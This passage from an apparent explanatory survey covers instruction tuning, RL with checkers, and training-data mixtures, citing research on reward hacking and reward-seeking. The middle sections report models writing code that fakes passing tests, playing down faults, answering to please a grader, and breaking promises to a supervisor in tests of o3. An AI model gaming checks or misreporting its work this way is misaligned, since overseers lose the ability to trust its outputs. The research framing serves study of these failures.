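The Qwen2.5 row shows how narrow this skill can be. That model had the highest IFBench score in the table, yet it was almost useless for general requests and solved only 15.3% of a set of grade-school math problems. It had been trained to satisfy constraints but lacked the general instruction tuning that Tülu 3 had received. It also wrote out its reasoning before replying and had about five times as many tokens to do so, which probably explains some of its lead on IFBench.

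### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same data

A checker can provide a reward for reinforcement learning or select good replies for a model to imitate, so the benefit of reinforcement learning needs a separate test. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply in a pair without sampling new replies. For DPO, they used five other models to write replies to 31,751 prompts, then paired a reply that passed every checker with a reply that failed at least one. They ran GRPO on the same prompts with the same checkers.

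Starting from Tülu 3 after supervised training only, GRPO reached 85.8% on IFEval and DPO reached 76.9%. GRPO's lead on IFBench was much smaller, at 28.6% to 25.2% from the same starting point and 30.6% to 29.3% from the version that had already had preference training. The choice of algorithm therefore explains only a little of the 19-point gain on IFBench. With checkers, GRPO can also train on hard prompts that a designer would have to discard if every prompt needed a correct reply, but this comparison removes that advantage by design. Many prompts could be lost this way, because the best of the five models satisfied all the constraints on only 26% of prompts, and the models mostly succeeded on the same easy ones.

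Comparisons by Chu and others (2025) and Huan and others (2025) found that reinforcement learning carried over to other tasks better than supervised fine-tuning. Shi, Han and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), training two Qwen models on the same mathematics data, once with each method. The averages below cover five question-answering tests on science, health care and common sense, none of which resembled the training data.

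| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 26.0 | 38.0 |
| Supervised | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| Reinforcement | 77.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.0 | 53.7 |
| Supervised | 69.2 | 40.8 |
| Reinforcement | 71.4 | 55.6 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the difference comes from supervised training, which lowered the average by 13 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by only two. Most of that loss comes from one test, CommonsenseQA, where the score fell from 77.6% to 30.1%. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain also comes from this test, where its score rose from 20.1% to 50.5%. Guessing among the test's five options would score 20%, so the untrained model may have known many answers but failed to give them in the expected form. Without CommonsenseQA, the three versions of each model still rank in the same order, but their averages are closer.

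To find out what had changed inside the models, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse crosscoder. This is a network that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features, so that researchers can see which features belong to which model. For each feature k, they compared the size of its contribution to the tuned model, T, and the original, O:

NRN_k = ‖W_k(T)‖ / (‖W_k(O)‖ + ‖W_k(T)‖)

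A value of 0.5 means the two models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means the feature is almost unique to the tuned model. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised training quickly introduced many specialized features and then changed the model little, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout and kept more of the original model's structure.

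Shi and colleagues then looked at questions that the reinforcement-trained model got right and the original got wrong, and picked out the features that were more active in the trained model across all tasks. Switching these features off made the trained model worse, and amplifying them made the original better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features directly.

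A plausible reason for the smaller changes is that reinforcement learning works on replies the model already gives, whereas the supervised model had to reproduce another model's reasoning. Lambert's book discusses this contrast under implicit regularization, a restraint that comes from the training method rather than an added penalty. This helps explain why the model keeps its abilities. The evidence that it will obey a new instruction is weaker, because all five tests used ordinary questions. IFBench is more relevant to instruction-following, and the advantage over DPO there was small.

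### Variety in agent environments

When an agent writes software or uses a browser, the checker inspects the result after many actions. The agent's situation includes files, error messages and web pages, so it is closer to the robot's situation than the summarizer's is. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), developers now train agents across about a million environments, and reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing power than pretraining.

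One failure shows how such variety can help. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and it kept doing so when they moved the coin. During training, getting the coin and running right had earned the same reward. If some training levels had put the coin on the left, only getting the coin would have worked on every level.

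But varied environments help a model generalize whatever behaviour they reward, including cheating. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes coding environments built with flaws that a model could exploit. The researchers made the flaws as different as possible so that models would learn to cheat in general, not memorize a few tricks. The FLAN and T0 teams varied their tasks for the same reason, but the behaviour they wanted to generalize was following instructions.

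### When the score and the instruction diverge

Pyatkin and colleagues found a real example like "Bridge bridge bridge". They gave one of their trained models a word problem about a flower shop's prices, with added constraints that included using the word "interview" at least five times, writing at least 972 words and highlighting at least six sections. The model ignored the word problem and repeated the required keywords in bold. More generally, GPT-4.1 judged that replies from before the training answered the underlying request better.

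As a remedy, they added a reward model trained on preferences. If a reply's checker reward V is above zero, its final reward is V + 1 when the reward model scores it above a threshold and V − 0.5 otherwise. In the bridge example, assuming only the two accurate summaries pass the threshold, "Council closes bridge" now earns 3 and "Bridge bridge bridge" earns 1.5. The accurate seven-word summary earns 2, so it outranks "Bridge bridge bridge", which met both constraints.

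This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, as the earlier table shows, but IFBench fell from 44.6 to 30. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the result as slightly lower on instruction-following, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench, where most of the gain disappeared. One possible reason, as the arithmetic above shows, is that a reply can now make up for a missed constraint by being good in other ways. The two runs also differed in length and in the number of replies per prompt, so the extra reward may not explain the whole drop.

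Similar failures occur in agents. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely write code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem, or play down faults in their work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four kinds of training environment, each with a loophole, and finds that models often learn to exploit the loophole without being told to.

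### Measuring reward-seeking

A model can exploit a checker out of habit. A model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" may have learned to do so without using any information about how it is graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, study a broader tendency that they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader in some way and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

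Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement, because a model may suspect that a statement about grading in its prompt is a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the model about the grader before testing it, by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents did not describe how any AI system behaved, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

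Their first attempts failed for an instructive reason. After reading that one authority preferred a coding style, a model might infer that others did too. It could then adopt the style to please the user, even though the documents had mentioned only the grader. So the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader G prefers a feature f and another authority D, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

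gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D does not − rate of f when D prefers f and G does not

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In 14 programming tests involving harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided with the grader more often. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient in general.

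In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
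|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version broke promises about as often before reading any documents, so it would be wrong to conclude that the documents taught it to. They did change its honesty, and it became almost completely honest once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, probably because both made honesty more prominent.

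These results apply to the versions and situations that Højmark and colleagues tested. The released o3 had safety training, and a model may think about graders when it writes code but not in conversation. Reinforcement learning with checkers doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points, but the one based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

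### What varied training selects for

Reward-seeking can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that depends only on the text of a prompt and its reply, the change in its average level after one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

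where s measures the trait in a reply, ω is the reply's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is the covariance. The trait becomes more common if the replies that gain probability tend to have it.

For example, suppose each of the four bridge replies has a probability of 0.25, and one update changes these to 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Then ω is 1.6 for the two rewarded replies and 0.4 for the others. Three of the four replies don't contain "the", and their total probability rises from 0.75 to 0.9. The covariance is 0.15, which equals the rise. No checker tested for "the", but short replies tend to leave it out, so the reward also made replies without it more likely. Soubki and colleagues trained small language models on arithmetic questions with hints from a user, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked how much the models' answers came to depend on wrong hints.

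*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) develops a related framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

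A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a trick works in only one environment, and a model tries it in 1% of its attempts there. The model also tries to work out what the grader rewards in 0.01% of its attempts across all environments. Assume that both approaches always succeed and that training consists of a million attempts.

| Environments | Successes for each separate trick | Successes for seeking reward |
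|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

With more environments, each trick gets less practice, while the general strategy of reward-seeking gets the same total amount. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments to catch up. The more careful model in *Physics of RL* has the same kind of trade-off, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

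Following the instruction is also a general strategy, so the same calculation favours it over narrow tricks. This partly supports the assumption that more varied tasks produce better instruction-following, and it fits the results on new constraints and string rewriting. The assumption fails when a model could learn either to follow instructions or to seek reward, since both strategies are general. If every checker is accurate, a model that follows instructions and one that seeks reward get the same score, however varied the tasks are. If a fraction ε of the environments reward a reply that violates the instruction, the first model scores at most 1 − ε on average, while the second can score 1. Adding more environments with the same proportion of flaws doesn't change that difference.

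None of these studies has shown that variety caused the change in o3. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run, so the later versions had also had more training of every kind. Testing this would require training the same model for equally long on few and on many environments, then measuring the gap. The theory still gives a reason to treat task variety and checker accuracy as separate requirements, since more varied tasks can make checker errors more consequential.

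Designers can't easily solve the problem by adding counterexamples, as they could with the coin. They could put misleading grader notes in the prompts and reward the model for ignoring them, for example by answering 3 when the user wants an odd number and the note favours even ones. But a reward-seeking model could pass by learning that such notes don't reliably describe the real grader. A high score on IFBench doesn't distinguish a model that follows the instruction from one that anticipates the checker, because both would give the same replies.

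## How does the choice of training tasks shape what the model does well?

An instruction-tuned model tends to do best on tasks like those it was trained on. In terms of goal conditioning, the instruction mixture is a probability distribution over goals. Designers choose which tasks it includes, how much weight each task gets and how many ways each is worded. They also choose the length and format of the answers and whether to include worked reasoning. In controlled experiments, changing one of these choices usually raises some scores and lowers others. Broader mixtures do better on average but still involve these trade-offs.

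### How sampling weights work

Suppose dataset k has weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1. Supervised fine-tuning then maximizes

J(θ) = Σ_k w_k × E_k[log π_θ(y | g, x)]

where E_k is the average over the examples in dataset k. The simplest rule makes each weight proportional to the dataset's size. With one dataset of 30,000 examples and another of 1,000, training draws from the first about 97% of the time and from the second about 3%.

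For FLAN, Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and counted no more than 3,000 of them when setting how often to sample from it. If one dataset contributes 30,000 examples and another contributes 1,000, they count as 3,000 and 1,000, so 75% of draws come from the large dataset and 25% from the small one. In 40,000 draws, the model sees each example from the large dataset about once and each example from the small one about ten times.

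T0's rule affects only datasets with more than 500,000 examples, treating each as if it had 500,000 divided by the number of its templates. A dataset with a million examples and ten templates would count as 50,000, but the two datasets above would keep their 97% to 3% split. FLAN's cap gives small datasets much more influence, but once most datasets reach the cap, the total weight of a task type depends mainly on how many datasets of that type the designers included.

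The weights matter most directly when datasets give different answers to the same request. Suppose the large dataset answers requests for a summary of the bridge article with a headline, "Council closes bridge", and the small one answers them with a full sentence. If the request is equally common in both datasets and nothing in the prompt tells them apart, the model that fits the data best writes the full sentence 3% of the time under proportional sampling and 25% of the time under FLAN's cap. In general, the best-fitting policy is

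π*(y | g, x) = Σ_k w_k p_k(g, x) p_k(y | g, x) / Σ_k w_k p_k(g, x)

where p_k(g, x) is how often the request occurs in dataset k, and p_k(y | g, x) is how often that dataset answers it with y. If only one dataset contains the request, its weight cancels out. A model with unlimited capacity and training would therefore learn the same reply whatever the weight, as long as it was above zero. Real models have limits, and users make requests that no dataset contains, so it takes experiments to find out how much the weights matter in practice.

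### Reasoning, reversed tasks and prompt format in Flan 2022

The Flan 2022 collection combines FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions with dialogue, programming and worked-reasoning data. Hyung Won Chung and others first used it in 2022 to tune models as large as the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Longpre and colleagues then tested what each feature of the recipe contributed by training a three-billion-parameter T5 model on the full mixture and on versions with one feature removed. In the table, the first three score columns are for zero-shot prompts, and the last is for prompts with solved examples.

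| Training mixture | Tasks seen in training | Worked-reasoning tasks | MMLU | MMLU with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 73.8 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without worked reasoning | 73.3 | 28.8 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| Without balanced weights | 71.2 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Without solved examples in training prompts | 72.5 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 38.7 |

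Each change lowered the score on MMLU, the held-out test, but made little difference to zero-shot scores on the training tasks. Removing the reversed tasks, such as writing a question for a given answer, lowered the MMLU score by nearly nine points. A designer who tested only on the training tasks would have seen little benefit from including reversed tasks.

Longpre and colleagues found that including solved examples in as few as 5% of training prompts improved zero-shot results, where the test prompt has no examples. Making at least 10% of training prompts zero-shot also improved results on prompts with examples. They had expected a trade-off between the two formats, and they conclude that mixing them helps in every setting. In their own results, however, the model scored 3.1 points higher on worked-reasoning tasks without examples when its training prompts had never included examples.

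Adding training tasks generally kept improving results on unfamiliar tasks, but scores on familiar tasks peaked at about 200 training tasks and then declined. For larger models, the peak came later and the decline was smaller.

Longpre and colleagues weighted six data sources equally, then removed one at a time and ranked the sources by their effect on MMLU. This narrowed the options, and they chose the final weights using their "practitioner's intuition". Removing the worked-reasoning data had lowered MMLU by only half a point but had cut the reasoning score from 41.4 to 29.1. The final weights raised MMLU from 47.3 to 48.1 and lowered the reasoning score slightly, to 40.1. A team that ranked the sources by their effect on reasoning would probably have chosen different weights. MMLU is a less independent test than it seems, because its scores helped determine the weights even though its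 questions were never used for training.

### Twelve datasets compared on one model

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately on each of twelve instruction datasets and on a mixture of seven, which they named Tülu. The table shows five of the twelve datasets. BBH is a set of hard tasks from BIG-bench, TydiQA has questions in many languages, and AlpacaEval gives the share of general requests on which GPT-4 rated the model's reply above one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

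| Training data | MMLU | Grade-school math | BBH | TydiQA | Coding | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not tested |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan 2022 (sample) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Worked reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca (answers by GPT-4) | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
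| ShareGPT (users' chatbot conversations) | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Among the twelve single datasets, five came first on at least one of the six tests. The mixture had the best average, 45.2, but came first on only two tests. On the other four, including data for other skills lowered the score, most of all on AlpacaEval, where the mixture scored 14 points below ShareGPT alone.

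Tuning on some datasets made the model worse. Super-NaturalInstructions cut its BBH score from 39.3 to 4.5 when it was prompted to write out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on data with few worked solutions makes a model lose the ability to write them. Short answers alone can't be the cause, because the answers in the Flan sample were even shorter on average and the model trained on it kept its BBH score.

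Answer length had a clearer effect on AlpacaEval. The model trained on ShareGPT, where answers average 358 tokens, won 70.5% of comparisons. Answers in the Flan sample average 31 tokens, and the model trained on it won 3.2%. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a reply. Long replies may often be better, but GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, also seems to rate replies higher just for being long. It gave a seven-billion-parameter Tülu model a higher win rate than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, but human raters found the larger model's replies acceptable more often.

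Training the 65-billion-parameter model on ShareGPT gave it a 73.6% win rate on AlpacaEval but lowered its TydiQA score from 56.8 to 31.6. Training it on the mixture gave a 61.8% win rate and left the TydiQA score almost unchanged. A designer who relied on AlpacaEval alone would have chosen ShareGPT.

The twelve datasets also differed in size, quality and the source of their answers, so not every difference in the results can be attributed to the choice of tasks. The study does give a rough sense of how much the data matter compared with pretraining. Average scores ranged from 20.9 to 45.2 when the same 13-billion-parameter model was trained on different data, and from 22.2 to 45.7 when four pretrained models of about seven billion parameters each were trained on the same mixture.

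### Building a mixture skill by skill

Later open projects chose a list of skills first and then looked for data to teach them. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) listed knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction-following, general chat and safety, and picked tests for each. For each skill, they found the best data mixture while ignoring the other tests, to estimate how high the score could go. They then combined these mixtures, and added and removed datasets to improve the skills that lagged. They kept a second set of tests unseen during development to check whether they had fitted the mixture too closely to the first set.

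The next table shows how removing one kind of data from the finished mixture affected an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots. The persona data consist of problems that a language model wrote from the perspective of an invented person, such as a machine-learning researcher.

| Mixture | Average of 12 scores | Grade-school math | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
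|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without math data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Removing each set of data mostly hurt the skill it targeted. The average score fell by one to two points each time, while five runs of the full mixture with different random seeds differed by only 0.3, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The data did not always have the intended effect. Lambert and colleagues report that removing the persona data lowered the scores for all its target skills, but the grade-school math score rose slightly.

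The 19-point drop on IFEval also shows how a test can shape the training data, because the designers generated the persona instructions from IFEval's constraint types.

Skills interfered with each other more in the ablations of *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model family with public data and code. Its developers started with 100,000 examples, added as many as 100,000 more from one category at a time, and trained an OLMo 2 model on each combination.

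| Training data | Average of 8 scores | Grade-school math | Coding | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 29.0 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| With more math | 29.3 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| With more code | 28.7 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| With precise instructions | 30.7 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| With WildChat | 30.9 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| With safety data | 27.0 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 |

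Adding math data raised the math score by almost ten points and lowered the IFEval score by almost eight. Surprisingly, adding precise instructions raised the math score more than math data did, but it lowered the coding score by over a third. The averages don't show these changes because they all fall within four points of each other. The developers found that nearly every category helped on at least one test, so they kept some data from every category. The final supervised mixture for the Instruct model has about 2.15 million prompts, 4% of them from FLAN.

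Adding training data for a skill doesn't always improve that skill. When the Olmo 3 team raised the share of coding prompts in preference training, coding scores fell. They suggest that improvement at this stage depends on the contrast between the better and worse reply in each pair, which doesn't necessarily follow the topic of the prompt. They eventually compared nine hand-designed mixtures with a nearly uniform sample, and one of the hand-designed mixtures performed best.

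Mixing tasks also helped in reinforcement learning. Training only on precise instructions raised a model's IFEval score but lowered its AlpacaEval score. Training on a mixture of math, code, instructions and chat led to a similar IFEval score without that loss. The mixture's advantage probably came partly from its chat rewards, which a language model assigned by judging whole replies.

In the chat portion of the preference data, the Olmo 3 team kept only pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote shorter replies and did worse on math tests, but the team preferred it in informal trials and made "a conscious decision to prioritize usability". Reasoning data also helped the version of the model that doesn't show its reasoning. Training this version on worked reasoning before direct answers raised its average score from 44.5 to 47.8 without making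 its replies noticeably longer.

Designers still choose the training tasks in recipes from 2026. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a fully open model for mathematics and web search, uses a mixture chosen by evaluating trial runs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's reasoning mixture but triples the tool-use data, which had made up about 2.5% of the tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models that learn to follow instructions during pretraining, from synthetic text written partly for that purpose. Their designers therefore choose the tasks before instruction tuning would normally begin.

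### Letting an algorithm choose the data

Testing mixtures by hand is slow, and the number of possible weightings is endless. Several methods therefore select data automatically. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start with a few examples of a target task and search a large collection for training examples that should help with it. They rely on gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how the loss on an example would change with each of the model's parameters. If one training step on example z uses learning rate η, the loss ℓ on a target example z′ changes by about

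−η × ⟨∇ℓ(z′), ∇ℓ(z)⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding up the results. A large positive product means that training on z should also reduce the loss on z′.

For instance, suppose a model has only two parameters, and its gradient on the target task, writing three-word summaries, is (3, 4). A training example with a short headline has gradient (1, 2), so its dot product with the target gradient is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. With a learning rate of 0.01, a training step on the headline should lower the target loss by about 0.11. A film review with the one-word answer "positive" has gradient (6, 0) and a dot product of 18, so it looks more useful than the headline.

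That ranking is misleading because examples with short answers tend to have large gradients regardless of their content. LESS corrects for this by dividing the product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The headline now scores 0.98 and the film review 0.60.

The full method has four steps:

1. Train a model briefly on a random 5% of the collection, saving a copy after each of four passes.
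2. Compute a gradient for every example in the collection with each saved copy, adjust it for the training algorithm, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute gradients for the target examples in the same way. Score each training example by its cosine with the target, summed over the four copies and weighted by the learning rate. If the target has several subtasks, use the highest score.
4. Train the final model on the top-scoring 5%.

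Xia and colleagues tested the method on about 270,000 training examples, with three base models and three target tests. Training on the selected 5% beat training on a random 5% in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It beat training on the whole collection in five, including all three tests with Mistral-7B. Training on everything can therefore be worse than training on a well-chosen part, at least when the designer cares about a single target.

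LESS seems to select examples based on more than shared words. When the target was a question in Bengali about a passage, two simpler methods picked other Bengali examples, such as one for hate-speech detection. LESS picked an English example of the same task type, in which the answer also had to come from a passage.

The designers choose the target for LESS by supplying examples of it. For TydiQA, they supplied nine, one for each language, and these determined which 13,500 or so examples the model trained on. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, but choosing data for another target then takes less than a minute, so a designer can quickly change the model's purpose by replacing a handful of examples. The method minimizes loss on the target answers, but Xia and colleagues caution that lower loss doesn't always mean better performance.

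Methods that set weights for whole datasets need a target as well. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) train on several small mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the loss from the amount of each kind of data, and solve for the weights with the lowest predicted validation loss. Their weights came close to those from an exhaustive search, and the losses on each kind of data averaged only 0.66% above the search's best. But someone has to choose the validation data and decide how much each kind counts in the combined loss.

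*FastMix* (2026) adjusts the weights by gradient descent instead. For a seven-billion-parameter math model and eight kinds of data, the search took 2.2 GPU hours, while two earlier methods took more than 115. Using less compute makes it easier to find good weights for a given objective, but it doesn't help determine whether that objective is right.

*DynamixSFT* (2025) needs no validation set, but it still depends on designers' choices. It learns during training which datasets give the highest reward, calculated by looking one training step ahead, and samples more from them. Designers choose the reward formula, and the method keeps the sampling weights near an initial mixture. The experiments used datasets from the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 collections, which people had already assembled with particular skills in mind.

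### Does broad coverage make the choice unimportant?

Some results support the idea that a mixture's exact composition might stop mattering if it covered nearly everything users ask for. In the formula for the best-fitting policy, the weights cancel out wherever the datasets don't disagree. The mixture of seven datasets had the best average in the Camels study, and Tülu 3's safety data hardly affected other skills. Larger models lost less on familiar tasks as Flan 2022 grew. Breadth is clearly valuable, since the string-rewriting models could not follow new rules at all until they had trained on hundreds of different ones.

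The best evidence against the view comes from Flan 2022, in which Longpre and colleagues changed the mixture weights but kept the same tasks. Without balanced weights, the model lost about five points on MMLU and eleven on BBH, a difference that task coverage can't explain. The model had only three billion parameters, and the effect may be smaller in larger ones. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found a similar conflict at eight billion parameters, where math and code benefited from opposite kinds of training data. It attributes the conflict to limited capacity and leaves open whether larger models have the same problem.

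Covering more tasks also means deciding what counts as a task and how much of each to include. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with only 0.3 billion parameters, sorts its data into 1,511 narrow categories within six broad families and uses the categories to set quotas. Giving every category the same quota would favor subjects that are split into more categories. If "writing" had twenty categories and "mathematics" had five, writing would get four times the weight. A designer could match the quotas to what users request, but different users want different things. The academic tasks in FLAN and T0 covered many skills but still served OpenAI's customers poorly.

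When two datasets answer the same request differently, a larger model or more training tasks can't determine which answer the model should give. A user who asks why the council closed the bridge might get one sentence from a model trained on academic datasets and several paragraphs from one trained on ShareGPT. Both replies follow the instruction, so a designer who mixes the two kinds of answer still has to decide how much weight to give each. The larger the model and the longer its training, the more closely its replies will match the proportions the designer chose.

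## What do designers decide about unstated, conflicting and refused requests?

People write short instructions and leave much of the goal unstated. Designers settle the rest beforehand through the answers they train models on, the guidelines they give labelers and the documents they publish about how models should behave. They also choose which requests a model should refuse and whose instruction it should follow when two people want different things. Users can change many of these choices by asking, but they have to know that an alternative exists.

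### What a short request leaves open

Suppose a council employee gives a model a letter from a bakery owner and types "Summarize this complaint." The owner writes that the council closed the bridge six weeks ago, that she has lost a third of her sales, and that the official who promised her a shuttle bus is a liar. She attaches the council's closure notice, which is only four weeks old.

| Left open | One reasonable reply | Another reasonable reply |
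|---|---|---|
| Length | One sentence | A paragraph covering each grievance |
| Tone | Keeps the word "liar" | Reports that she feels misled |
| Errors | Repeats "six weeks" | Adds that the notice is only four weeks old |
| What counts as done | Stops after the summary | Adds a draft answer to the owner |

All of these replies carry out the instruction. If u stands for one complete set of choices, the policy is a weighted mixture:

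π(y | g, x) = Σ_u p(u | g, x) × π(y | g, x, u)

The weights p(u | g, x) are the model's default behaviour. Four questions with two options each give 16 possible sets of answers. A user who asks for "one neutral sentence" settles length and tone. That leaves four sets, and training still determines how the model chooses among them.

In supervised training, a model learns from example answers how to handle what a request leaves unstated. Answers in ShareGPT are more than ten times as long as those in the Flan sample, so a model trained on ShareGPT will probably write a paragraph when the request doesn't specify a length. If most demonstrators replaced insults with neutral wording, the model will tend to do the same. It also learns when a task is complete from where the example answers end.

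Errors in requests are harder to cover because the training data may contain few of them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their training set had few prompts with false premises. If designers don't consider such prompts, the model still has a default response, but one that nobody chose. OpenAI now addresses these prompts in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

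### Whose judgment InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues discuss their own influence in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?" The roughly 40 labelers, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, had the most direct influence. They had to guess what customers intended because they saw each prompt but not where the reply would appear. For the complaint, a labeler would have to guess whether the summary was for a busy official or for the owner's lawyer.

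The researchers had selected these labelers partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers then wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. These labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The second group, who took no screening test, agreed slightly more often, about 77% of the time, which suggests that the selection did not produce much of the first group's agreement.

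Customers influenced the result by supplying the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in OpenAI's networks. A customer's aims may also differ from those of its users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to maximize the time users spend on its platform.

One of the guidelines for labelers seems to have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight, even though the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedged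 replies in general. They didn't test this by training with a different guideline, but the explanation fits how reward models work, since they are trained on the choices labelers make while following a guideline and not on the guideline itself.

Labelers also needed a rule for cases where being helpful conflicted with being truthful or harmless. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first, because doing otherwise required design decisions that the researchers left for later work. In the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". If the council employee asked for a summary that made the owner look dishonest, labelers following these rules would prefer the requested summary during training, but one that was fair to her letter during evaluation.

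### How a majority becomes a default

Labelers' disagreements tend to disappear during reinforcement learning. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons, so the data rarely showed where labelers would disagree. Across many similar comparisons, however, a reward model learns what proportion of labelers prefer each kind of response. Suppose three-quarters of labelers prefer the neutral summary of the complaint and a quarter prefer the one that keeps "liar". The reward model fits these preferences best when it scores the neutral summary higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

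Leaving aside InstructGPT's pretraining term, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from the supervised model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

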